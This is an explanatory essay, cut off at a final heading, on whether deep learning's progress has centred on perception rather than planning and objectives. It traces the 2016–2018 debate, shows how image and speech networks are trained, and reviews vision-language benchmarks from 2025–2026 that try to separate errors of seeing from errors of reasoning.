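# Whether deep learning has advanced perception further than planning and objectives

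## The claim, and the parts of an agent it compares

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples, so engineers don't have to write out how to do a task such as recognising a face. They set up an artificial neural network, which is made of layers of simple arithmetic operations, and run a training procedure that adjusts the millions of numbers inside it until its outputs are right. The idea is decades old but drew little notice until 2012, when a deep network won ImageNet, a contest in naming the objects in photographs. Deep networks improved speech recognition at about the same time, and in 2016 Google released a version of its translation service built on one. Between 2016 and 2018, many researchers concluded that these were successes of perception, the step from raw sound or pixels to a description of what is there. They thought there had been little progress on planning,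 which is working out what to do, or on objectives, which are what the actions are meant to achieve.

In supervised learning, every training example comes with its right answer. For handwritten digits, as the psychologist Gary Marcus explains in *Deep Learning* (2018), the inputs are images and the answers are labels that give the digit each image shows. John Launchbury, an office director at DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes the training procedure (DARPA, 2017). Training starts with random calculations, runs an example through them, compares the result with the right answer, adjusts the calculations a little, and repeats this 50,000 or 100,000 times.

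Reinforcement learning uses no labelled answers. The system tries actions, a number called the reward scores the results, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward carries much less information than a label. In *A Path to AI*, Yann LeCun (2017) estimated that a reward provides a few bits per trial, while a labelled example provides ten to ten thousand bits.

A language model is a large network trained to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. Developers usually train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, so that it answers questions, reasons and uses tools. Many such models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model takes its own earlier words as input, so the steps work rather like scratch paper. Language models of this kind played almost no part in the debate of 2016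 to 2018.

### What researchers said between 2016 and 2018

Enthusiasts and critics of deep learning largely agreed on which tasks it handled well. Marcus quotes a 2016 rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate, that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. That covers recognising a face but not planning a journey. LeCun, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory and had helped invent the networks in question, said at MIT in November 2017 that deep learning had caused revolutions in perception and language understanding. The abstract of that lecture, *How Could Machines Learn as Efficiently as Animals and Humans?*, adds that nearly all these successes relied on supervised learning, and that a machine would need a predictive model of the world to plan.

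DARPA expressed the claim as ratings of four abilities: perceiving, learning, abstracting and reasoning. In *Powerful But Limited*, its director, Arati Prabhakar, described reasoning as the ability "to plan and to decide" and credited deep learning and related statistical methods with very little of it. DARPA gave the opposite ratings to older systems built from hand-written rules, such as tax software and scheduling programs, which it considered strong at reasoning through the facts of a case but poor at perceiving.

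Marcus put it more bluntly in a talk that O'Reilly's *AI needs a training reboot* summarises. He described perception as the major focus of deep learning, and object recognition as most of that focus. He found common sense, planning, analogy and reasoning missing. In his January 2018 paper, he expected trouble with planning and movement because both need hierarchies, in which large steps contain smaller ones, while the networks of the time learned correlations among features on a single level. His evidence was indirect, chiefly that robots generally failed to transfer abstract plans to new surroundings.

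Most of these critics were concerned with reasoning and planning. They mentioned objectives less often, and usually as an engineering nuisance. *Deep learning*, a March 2018 post on the blog Thinking Complete, relays the researcher Irpan's complaint that reward functions are hard to design. A reward given only for reaching the goal is precise, but the system seldom gets there by trial and error. Rewards for intermediate steps are easier to earn but also easier to exploit.

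In October 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander compared perception and motivation in a Slate Star Codex essay, *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* He asked whether the new neural networks should change how people think about the dangers of AI, a subject then dominated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view of machines as strategic agents that maximise a programmed goal. Alexander noted that the networks resemble the brain's sensory cortices. Low layers pick out edges, middle layers assemble edges into shapes, and high layers assemble shapes into subjects. He found machines matching people at recognising faces more unsettling than machines beating them at chess, because evolution had shaped human brains to recognise faces but not to play chess.

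He then described two opposing views of what remained to be done. On the engineer's view, a network that categorises things is a tool, like a program that proves theorems. Something still has to want theorems proved and use the proofs, and that something will need a new design, probably closer to ordinary programming. On the biologist's view, the whole brain runs on similar cells doing similar work, and evolution built it in small steps. The frontal lobe, which people associate with planning and will, probably evolved from the sensory areas of fish. Anyone who has rebuilt the sensory cortex may therefore need only small changes to get planning and motivation, and the result would have a human jumble of desires instead of a single goal to maximise. Alexander leaned towards the biologist's view and suggested that a network might even learn morality the way it learns the category "bird". He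 labelled the whole essay uninformed speculation.

The weak point in the biological argument is the word "similar". One reader objected under the essay that the visual cortex is among the simplest areas of the brain, with signals running mainly forward from layer to layer, whereas other areas are full of feedback loops, which are far harder to stabilize. Another reader replied that many deep networks already contained such loops. Neither could settle the matter from anatomy, but the two perspectives lead to different predictions. If the biologist is right, planning should start to improve once researchers modify the same networks and train them differently, whereas if the engineer is right, improvement should require a new invention.

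Adnan Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, explained the success in perception without appealing to the brain. He contrasted two ways to find a dog wearing a hat in a photograph. One is to represent knowledge about dogs and hats and reason from it. The other is to fit a function from pixels to labels, much as a student fits a curve to laboratory measurements. He argued that fitting had succeeded because data, computing power and statistical technique had improved, and because some tasks turned out to have functions compact enough to fit. He also argued that the field had lowered its standards. Users of web translation were content with the gist, while early researchers had judged their systems by how far they fell short of perfection.

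Darwiche also observed that eagles see better than any machine of the time but cannot build a telescope. When someone answered that no animal plays Go, he pointed out that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the human champion, combined its networks with search and other techniques going back fifty years. Yet his framework does not settle where the boundary lies. He conceded that any behaviour can be written as a function from inputs to outputs, so what matters is whether the function for planning is small enough to store and to learn, which nobody knew in 2017.

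Hector Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, similarly distinguished learners, which derive a function from data or experience, from solvers, which compute the answer to a problem from its description, without training. He compared the two on Atari video games. DQN, a deep reinforcement learner, needed long training and then played quickly, by reaction. IW(1), a search algorithm, played about as well from the start but searched for half a second before each move. Geffner likened the pair to fast intuition and slow analysis in human thought, and argued that learners alone could not provide the slow analysis. He cited AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, as an effective combination of learner and solver, in which search improves the network's moves and the network guides the search.

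### An agent and its parts

An agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and puts out actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets out this loop in its standard mathematical form. The world is in some state *s*, most of which the agent cannot observe directly. Perception estimates *s* from the latest and earlier observations, ideally by giving a probability for each possible state. The world model gives P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that state *s′* comes next if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.

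The objective enters as a reward *r* at each step. Planning uses the world model to work out where each course of action leads, and selects the action with the highest expected sum of rewards:

E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Control then carries out the chosen action in real time, through motors or a steering wheel, and the next observation arrives. LeCun drew nearly the same diagram in 2017, with a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise.

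One advantage of keeping these parts separate is that an agent with a good world model can take on a new task when its reward changes, whereas an agent that has only learned which actions were rewarded in the old task must start again. Il-Seok Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, stresses this separation between learning how the world works and deciding what to do.

Suppose a person asks a kitchen robot for a cup that stands behind a kettle of hot water. The robot can reach straight for the cup, which takes one step and works nine times in ten but otherwise tips the kettle over. Or it can move the kettle first and then reach, which takes two steps, works 95 times in 100 and does no harm when it fails. A delivered cup earns 10 points, a spilt kettle loses 50 and each step loses 1, with γ set to 1. Reaching straight is worth 9 − 5 − 1 = 3 points on average and moving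 the kettle first is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, so a sound agent moves the kettle first. The table shows what happens when a single part of the agent goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Value of reaching straight | Value of moving the kettle first | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 7.5 | Moves the kettle, then fetches the cup |
| Perception: it misses the steel kettle against a steel wall | 8.5 | not considered | Reaches straight |
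| World model: it puts the chance of tipping at 1 in 100 | 8.4 | 7.5 | Reaches straight |
| Planning: it looks only one step ahead | 3 | −1 | Reaches straight |
| Objective: nobody gave spills a cost | 8 | 7.5 | Reaches straight |
| Control: the gripper closes too late | 3 | 7.5 | Moves the kettle, then drops the cup |

Four different faults lead to the same arm movement and, one time in ten, the same puddle. Someone who sees only the puddle cannot tell which part to repair, so comparing the parts requires tests that isolate each one. DARPA's 2004 desert race for driverless cars happened to provide such a test. No car got further than eight miles. Prabhakar reports that the vehicles followed their GPS waypoints very accurately but either missed obstacles or registered ones that were not there, which places the fault in perception. Five cars finished a year later, with software that used probability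 to interpret the sensor data.

Not all real systems separate these parts. DeepMind's Atari player was a single network that mapped screen pixels to joystick positions without simulating what would happen next. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), by contrast, split their agent in *World Models* into a large network that predicted the environment and a small one that chose actions. They could train the small network entirely inside the large one's predictions before moving it to the actual task.

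An agent built on a language model runs the same loop in text. For the household tasks in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the state is the prompt, which consists of the task, the five most recent observations and actions, the current observation and the permitted actions. During training, the language model proposes several actions, a world model predicts the observation that would follow each, and a further estimate gives the chance of success from there. The world model can itself be a suitably prompted language model. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), one prompt contains the goal, the current observation and a proposed action, and the reply describes what the agent would observe next. This setting requires almost no perception because the observations are already described in words, so a good result is evidence about planning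 but little evidence about sight.

### Three readings of "concentrated in perception"

The claim that progress is concentrated in perception can mean that perception is nearest to human level, that it improves fastest, or that it receives most of the research. People who made the claim seldom said which they meant, and one reading can be true while another is false.

Judging nearness to human level means comparing the scores of machines and people on the same tasks, for each part of an agent. A Stanford study panel reported in September 2016 that computers could for the first time do some narrowly defined visual classification tasks better than people (reprinted in AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)*, 2021). A machine that matched people at planning but failed to see things a child sees would count against the claim under this reading. Darwiche's remark about the lowered bar applies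 here too, because a system may equal people on a benchmark and still fall far short of them on the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

Some parts of an agent also have better tests than others. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes to test systems on unpublished tasks, collect results from a representative sample of adults, and place each system within the human range for each ability. Its list of the abilities with the fewest good tests includes executive functions, psychologists' term for planning and self-restraint, but not perception, so there is less evidence for judging planning. *A Definition of AGI* applies human psychological tests across ten domains and reports uneven scores, with totals of 27% for the language model GPT-4 and 57% for its successor GPT-5. The most serious deficit it found was in long-term memory storage, which belongs to neither perception nor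 planning, though LeCun (2016), in *Obstacles to progress in AI*, had listed episodic memory among the breakthroughs needed.

Comparing speeds of improvement requires trend lines. Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) gathered them by field and found that deep learning had produced sudden jumps in image and speech recognition, but none in chess, Go or the language tasks with a long enough record. The results for translation and arcade games were unclear. Constantin tentatively suggested that deep learning might suit sensory data best. Her trends are the best early evidence for the claim, but they also show how easily a rate of improvement can be misread. She first wrote that image recognition was slowing down, then corrected herself because accuracy cannot pass 100%, so gains in percentage points must shrink near the top. On a scale that counts each halving of the error as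 an equal step, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady apart from the jump in 2012.

One part of an agent can improve faster than the others and still perform worse. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), agents that operate a computer went from about 12% to 66.3% on a standard test during 2025. Their failures fell by more than half, but they still scored about six points below people. Such a rise on multi-step tasks counts against the view that perception improves fastest, unless the agents had been failing because they misread the screen. Broader surveys give weaker evidence. The follow-up Stanford panel of 2021, in AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, reported major progress over five years in almost every standard area, including planning and decision-making, but such a list provides no scale for comparing them.

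If the claim is about research effort, the evidence would be counts of papers, people and money. The 2016 panel's survey of "hot" areas suggests that perception received more effort than planning. Computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning each have their own entry, but planning has none. Darwiche complained in 2017 that the success of neural networks was leading people to question investment in knowledge representation, symbolic reasoning and planning. However, the count depends on how fields are classified. AI100 filed language processing under machine perception, and filing it under reasoning would make the spread much more even. Effort also bears on the dispute between Alexander's engineer and his biologist. If planning lagged only because few people worked on it with deep networks, more researchers and computing power should have been enough to advance it, whereas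 in the engineer's view those researchers would first have had to invent a different kind of machine.

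## Recognising speech and images

Much of the early evidence that deep learning had advanced perception came from tests of naming the object in a photograph and transcribing telephone calls. Between 2015 and 2017, networks matched people on the best-known tests of each kind. Newer tests require a system to understand a scene as well as label it, and the leading models of 2026 still do far worse than people on several of them.

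### How a network learns to label a picture

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size for these networks, has red, green and blue brightness values for each pixel, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. Its first layer contains small grids of adjustable numbers called weights, perhaps three pixels by three. The network places a grid over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it, adds up the products, and repeats this at every other position. A grid with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right gives a large total where dark on the left meets light on the right, so it detects vertical edges. The network sets negative totals to zero and passes the results to the next layer, which treats them as a new picture. Later layers can therefore respond to combinations of edges,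 such as an eye or a wheel.

The last layer produces a score *z* for each category. The network turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results:

*p*ᵢ = *e*^*z*ᵢ / (*e*^*z*₁ + *e*^*z*₂ + … + *e*^*z*ₙ)

Suppose a network with three categories gives "cat" a score of 2, "fox" 1 and "dog" 0. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the photograph shows a fox, the error *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability of "fox", about 1.4. It would be zero if the network had given "fox" a probability of 100%.

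Next comes the correction. Working backwards from the last layer to the first, the training procedure calculates how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the size of the step. If the correction acted directly on the scores with η = 1, it would subtract 0.67 from "cat", add 0.76 to "fox" and subtract 0.09 from "dog", raising the probability of "fox" from 24% to 55%. Real steps are far smaller, because every weight affects many pictures and a change that makes the network better with foxes may make it worse with cats. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network labels a new picture in a single pass.

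### How sound becomes text

A microphone also produces a list of numbers, typically 16,000 readings of air pressure per second. The software cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 thousandths of a second and measures the energy at each pitch. The result resembles a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other, and a network can process it much as it would process a picture. For each slice, the network gives a probability to every possible letter or speech sound.

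Training on speech is harder than training on photographs because a transcript gives the words but not when each letter starts. One common solution, connectionist temporal classification, adds a blank symbol and lets neighbouring slices of audio share a letter. The outputs "c, c, blank, a, t" and "c, a, a, blank, t" both collapse to "cat". Training adds up the probabilities of all the outputs that collapse to the right transcript and adjusts the weights to raise that sum, so nobody has to mark the timing by hand.

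Sound alone often leaves several possibilities open. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound nearly the same, so recognisers also take into account how probable each sequence of words is. Some of the progress in transcription therefore came from better prediction of language and not from better hearing. The standard measure is the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If a person says "recognise speech" and the system transcribes it as "wreck a nice beach", there are two wrong words and two extra ones, so the error rate is 200%. The formula counts a missing "um" the same as a missing "not".

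### The results that prompted the claim

The ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. In 2012 the winning deep network had an error of 15.3%, while the runner-up, which used older methods, had 26.2%. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015.

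The human error rate in these comparisons, 5.1%, came from a single person. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, labelled 1,500 pictures after practising on 500. A second volunteer, who practised less, had an error rate of 12.0% on 258 pictures. The categories include about 120 breeds of dog, and more than a third of Karpathy's mistakes involved fine distinctions of that kind. About a quarter arose because he had not realised that the right category was on the list. The contest therefore tested knowledge of an unusual list of categories as well as eyesight. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, a 2020 review, limited the claim of human-level accuracy to ImageNet's photographs and excluded real-world pictures.

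The speech results came from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on set topics. In October 2016 Microsoft reported a word error rate of 5.9% for its system, the same as the professional transcribers it had hired. IBM reached 5.5% in March 2017 but put the human rate at 5.1%, because it had several people transcribe the calls and used the best result. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% in August. Most of the speakers in the Switchboard test also appeared in the training recordings. On calls between friends and relatives, which are less tidy, IBM measured 10.3% for its system and 6.8% for people.

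Recognisers have improved since then, but their accuracy still depends on the setting and on the speaker's accent and dialect. Canary-Qwen, an English recogniser that NVIDIA released in 2025, had a word error rate of 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks and 10.2% on meetings, where people hesitate and talk over one another. When NVIDIA added noise as loud as the voice to the audiobooks, the error rate rose to about 10%. In 2020 researchers at Stanford tested five commercial systems and found an average error rate of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, but the test came three years after the announcements of human parity.

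Speech recognition now covers far more languages. In November 2025 Meta released a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, which got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. Only about a third of the languages with the least training audio reached that level. Speech recognition therefore fits the 2016 claim best where the recording is clean and the language has plenty of transcribed audio.

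### Right labels without the whole shape

A network can also match people's scores by relying on different features of a picture. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, a 2018 study, found that surface texture was as strong a cue as shape for the networks it examined. These networks detected short stretches of outline but were little affected by how those stretches fitted together. ImageNet seldom exposes this weakness, because ordinary photographs show a cat's outline and its fur together.

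Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University separated shape from texture in a much larger study in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they compared people with more than 200 networks, using 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but removed the usual outline. Every network did worse than people on the silhouettes, and none reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, even though the networks differed widely in design and training.

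*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, used pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. Without shading to show depth, five leading networks identified the object by its shape in 35% of trials, and people did so in 87%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers told people whether to go by shape or texture, but read the networks' probabilities for both answers. Even when the researchers counted either answer as correct, the networks reached only 61%.

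These experiments tested networks that label objects. They are evidence that a human-level score on ImageNet did not imply human-like vision, but they cannot show how well the language models of 2026 understand photographs, because those models process images differently.

### How a language model takes in a picture

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images or video as well as text. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each converted into a long list of numbers. A picture must take the same form before the model can use it. *Visual Funnel* (Jung, Go and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The software divides the picture into a grid of square patches. An encoder, itself a deep network, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. A connector converts these lists into tokens that the language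 model can read. The model receives these tokens together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

A model can lose detail before it starts to analyse a picture. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches, each 14 pixels square. If the original photograph is 4,032 pixels wide, a road sign 120 pixels across shrinks to 10 pixels, narrower than one patch. The language model cannot zoom in on the sign afterwards because it never receives the original pixels.

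Jung and colleagues tested whether models answer more accurately when given extra, enlarged sections of the same picture, without retraining. On questions about infographics, which contain small print, the accuracy of the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 34.2% to 49.6%. On a general set of questions about photographs, it rose only from 78.9% to 79.5%. Cropping too tightly caused new errors. For example, a model mistook a parking space for a traffic lane because the surroundings were missing, so they supplied several crops, from close-up to wide.

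Newer models use more tokens for larger pictures, so shrinking pictures probably explains less of the models' difficulty than it used to. Other difficulties remain at any resolution. A photograph is flat, so two objects that touch in it may be ten metres apart in the scene. A video contains thousands of frames, but a model may receive only a few hundred. The model also usually has to answer in words, even when a person would trace a line with a finger.

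### Tests that a child could pass

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, built a test of this last group of skills. They took their ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, and collected 388 questions that need hardly any reading or general knowledge. Some require finding the shape that differs from the rest, following a line through a tangle, or working out the hidden side of a solid object. Two experts checked each question and had to agree on the answer and on how to reach it.

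Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. That was about 15 points ahead of the next-best model and about 20 points behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. Results varied greatly by task. Adults followed connecting lines correctly 89.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for Gemini and 31.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Gemini did much better at counting matching patterns, scoring 61.4% against 92.7% for adults.

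These scores date from January 2026, and several generations of models have appeared since. Some of the gap may also come from the form of the answer, because a model that cannot describe a line's route in words may still have some ability to trace it. Chen and colleagues made a second version in which image generators draw the solution on the picture, and found promising but unreliable results on tasks such as following a path.

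### Humanity's Sixth Sense

The most detailed recent test covers what people infer from everyday scenes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, put 522 questions about photographs and video clips to 25 models and 20 people. The people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. Most models scored below 40%.

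Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a question that shows a photograph of horses pulling a plough and asks whether the chains are carrying its weight. They are, because they are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered on each of three attempts that the chains hung slack. Another question shows a small robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air and asks what would have to happen before it could move by itself. GPT-6 Sol replied that it needed power and a program, but did not say that it had to be turned over.

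Elorian, a start-up that builds visual models, made the test with Scale AI, a data company. Elorian stands to benefit when its rivals' models score badly, so it is worth looking closely at how the two organisations chose the questions. The dataset is public, though, and other researchers can run the test themselves.

Human writers produced 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review reduced them to 522. Reviewers rejected any question that needed special expertise and any that a person could settle just by enlarging part of the picture. The second rule removed pure recognition tasks, so the result does not measure how well GPT-6 Astra reads a sign or names a bird. Reviewers also had to agree unanimously on the answer. This favours the human score because it excludes questions that divide people, although removing ambiguous questions should help models too. Some debatable answers remain. For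 a picture of a heap of broken gravestones, GPT-6 Astra suggested an earthquake, while the official answer is that the cause cannot be determined from the picture.

Guessing contributed little to the scores. When the researchers withheld the pictures and clips, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, and most of the questions it still got right had two possible answers. The choice of grader also seems to matter little. Claude Opus 5 compared each answer with a written list of requirements, and when the researchers repeated part of the grading with models from OpenAI and Google, the verdicts agreed more than 95% of the time.

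### Why the models failed

Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to a failure to infer something the scene does not show, and 5% to reasoning. Because of how they sorted the answers, these percentages are weaker evidence than they seem that today's models can reason well about a scene once they have perceived it correctly.

Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes using the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, without the picture or the chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra's final answers averaged about 40 tokens, roughly two sentences. If such an answer says that two more books will not fit on a shelf, it shows that the model misjudged the space, but not whether it saw too small a gap or failed to consider that somebody could push the leaning books upright. Either mistake would count as an error of size and fit, and therefore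 of perception.

The choice of categories also affects the totals. The reasoning group includes only three causes: taking the wrong viewpoint, misjudging a line of sight and mistaking a consequence. "Missed the decisive cue", the largest single cause at 21%, is grouped with unseen facts, although a cue that a model overlooks is often visible. Counting it as perception would raise perception's share to 74%. The finding that perception causes more trouble than logic is plausible, but the 5% figure for reasoning mostly reflects how the researchers defined the groups.

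Another part of the study gives firmer evidence because it changed what the models could do. The researchers ran four combinations of model and harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and memory. The tools let a model crop, enlarge and re-examine the pictures. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra improved less, reaching 59.3%. Wrong identifications and missed cues became less common, as one would expect if the models had not examined the pictures closely enough the first time.

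Tools hardly changed the number of depth errors. The models mistook an overlap in the flat picture for contact or alignment in space 102 times without tools and 101 times with them. Enlarging a photograph does not show the scene from the side, so a model must infer distance from shadows, relative sizes and knowledge of ordinary objects. People do this easily, but it is unclear whether this is perception or reasoning.

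### Looking harder and thinking longer

*Perception First* (Alavi, 2026) tested whether more reasoning before the answer would help a model with video questions whose answers never appear in a single frame. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.2% by majority vote over five attempts. Alavi then wrote a procedure for the hardest questions, about which object is nearer. The model had to decide whose viewpoint counted, check which object hid part of the other, and then compare sizes and other signs of depth. The score dropped to 75.4%, which suggests that poor reasoning was not the model's main problem.

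The test had only 172 questions, so that drop amounts to about ten answers. But similar attempts with smaller models also mostly failed. Telling one model to describe the layout first lowered its score by 6.1 points on a larger set of questions. Breaking the question into parts raised a weak model's score by 1.6 points but lowered a stronger model's by 2.1. Alavi read the reasoning behind 47 of Gemini's errors and found that the logic was usually sound but started from a false observation, such as placing the wrong object in the foreground.

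The 81.2% is about two points below the 83.0% that non-expert people scored, but the real gap is probably wider because the human figure comes from a different set of questions. Alavi found that the same system scored 5 to 8 points higher on the test questions than on the other set. Gemini averaged 73.9% across question types in a single attempt at 180 questions from the harder set, with equal numbers of each type, while people averaged 85.6% on the full set.

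Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, studied attention to find out why longer reasoning can reduce accuracy. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each token draws on the others. The researchers used 1,450 questions about text in photographs, for which people had already marked the relevant area. For each model, they divided the average attention on patches inside that area by the average over the whole picture. A ratio above 1 means that patches in the relevant area get more attention than the average patch. The ratio was higher when the models answered correctly. Both the ratio and accuracy fell when the models were prompted to reason step by step.

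A common cause, such as the difficulty of the question, could explain that correlation. Peng and colleagues therefore also increased the models' attention to relevant areas during reasoning, and scores rose by 1 to 6 points. The models were small by the standards of 2026, so the effect may be weaker in the largest ones. The study also complicates Alavi's account, because in most of the failures they examined, the model's description of the scene was mostly correct but its answer was wrong, often after it had focused on something irrelevant.

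In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered 161 questions about scientific images such as laboratory gels, using tools to run code and examine the images. Each model attempted every question three times and received credit only if all three answers were right. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each answered roughly three quarters of the questions correctly at least once, but Kimi scored only 45% because its answers varied between attempts.

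Inspecting an image more did not reliably produce better answers here either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. One question asked for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, read off a scale at the side of the gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 viewed the picture 20 times, drew guide lines on it, and gave the wrong range, apparently because it had measured the printed label next to the spot. Artificial Analysis gives no human score in its launch article, so these results are better evidence of how consistent the models are than of how far they are from human level.

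### Separating seeing from reasoning

The studies so far infer the cause of an error from the error itself. A more direct method is to give one model's description of a picture to another model and see whether the second model's answers improve.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, did this with visual puzzles that many researchers treat as tests of abstract reasoning. In one set, ACRE, six pictures show various objects and whether a board lights up when they are present. The solver must work out which objects light the board and predict what new combinations will do. A vision-language model first described each picture separately, so that the description could not reveal the rule. A model then used these descriptions to help solve the puzzle. Wang and colleagues used the weak LLaVA-1.5 and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o, released in 2024.

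| Model that describes the pictures | Model that solves the puzzle | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.5% |
| None | GPT-4o | 93% |

Replacing only the descriptions closed about 85% of the gap between the two models. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently reason well enough to solve most of these puzzles but seldom recognised the objects correctly. It did better even when given its own descriptions, which means that the image tokens contained some information that the model did not use when it had to recognise the objects and solve the puzzle in one step.

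The swap changes more than how accurately the model sees the picture, because a written list of objects, colours and shapes is also limited to what matters and is in the form that a language model handles best. GPT-4o may therefore have done part of the reasoning when it wrote the descriptions, even though they left out the rule. ACRE also suits the method, because a short list captures everything relevant in the scene. With Alavi's videos, by contrast, descriptions written without knowledge of the question lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, since they tended to omit the detail needed to answer it.

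Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, extended the method to four open models and 17 tests, and made the swap in both directions. They began with the questions that a model had answered wrongly. In one direction, a stronger model described the picture and the original model tried the question again. In the other, the original model supplied the description and the stronger model did the reasoning. If *n* is the number of original errors, *P* the number that better descriptions repair and *R* the number that better reasoning repairs, the two measures are:

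room for better perception = *P* / *n*  and  room for better reasoning = *R* / *n*

The shares can add up to more than 100% because both swaps may repair the same error. Averaged over the 17 tests, better perception repaired 43% to 48% of each model's errors, and better reasoning repaired 33% to 43%. A test's name did not reliably indicate which swap would repair more errors. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, better perception repaired two to three times as many errors as better reasoning for every model. On MMMU, which has university-level questions, better reasoning repaired more errors, by a slight to substantial margin.

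The procedure gives perception a small advantage. After receiving a better description, the original model could succeed either with the picture or without it, and one success was enough. The reasoning swap allowed one attempt per stronger model and counted only if that model could also solve the question from the picture itself. This advantage could explain part of the difference between the two averages, which is only roughly 3 to 12 points depending on the model. The study does establish that perception and reasoning both limit these models, in proportions that differ from test to test.

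Yang and colleagues then trained two of the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The 4-billion-weight model improved from 30.3% to 37.1% on a test of visual mathematics but only from 24.8% to 25.7% on a test of basic perception. The smaller model gained 4.6 points on the mathematics test and lost 1.4 on the perception test. Across the tests, gains were smaller where better descriptions had repaired more errors. Rewarding final answers evidently improves these models' reasoning about pictures more than their perception of them.

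### How quickly the gap is closing

Successive models' scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense suggest that perception is still improving, although a gap of nearly 40 points to the human score remains. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%. GPT-6 Astra closed more than a third of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the human score. Anthropic's models improved from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.5% for Opus 5 and 44.6% for Opus 5.5. Meta's Muse Spark gained 13 points between two versions.

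Progress was less regular than those pairs imply. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna did no better than its predecessor. The published ranking includes no Gemini 4 model, so it may understate the best performance available in December 2026. Future scores will be harder to interpret because developers can now train on similar questions, which could raise a model's score without making it much better at judging unfamiliar scenes.

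The remaining errors are spread unevenly. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points on the video questions when the researchers raised the frame limit from 10 to 500. But it correctly answered only 22% of the questions about what is within reach at its highest reasoning-effort setting, the same as at the lowest setting tested. Judging reach matters little for answering questions about documents, but a robot needs to do it every time it picks something up.

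## Translation as a test of what counts as perception

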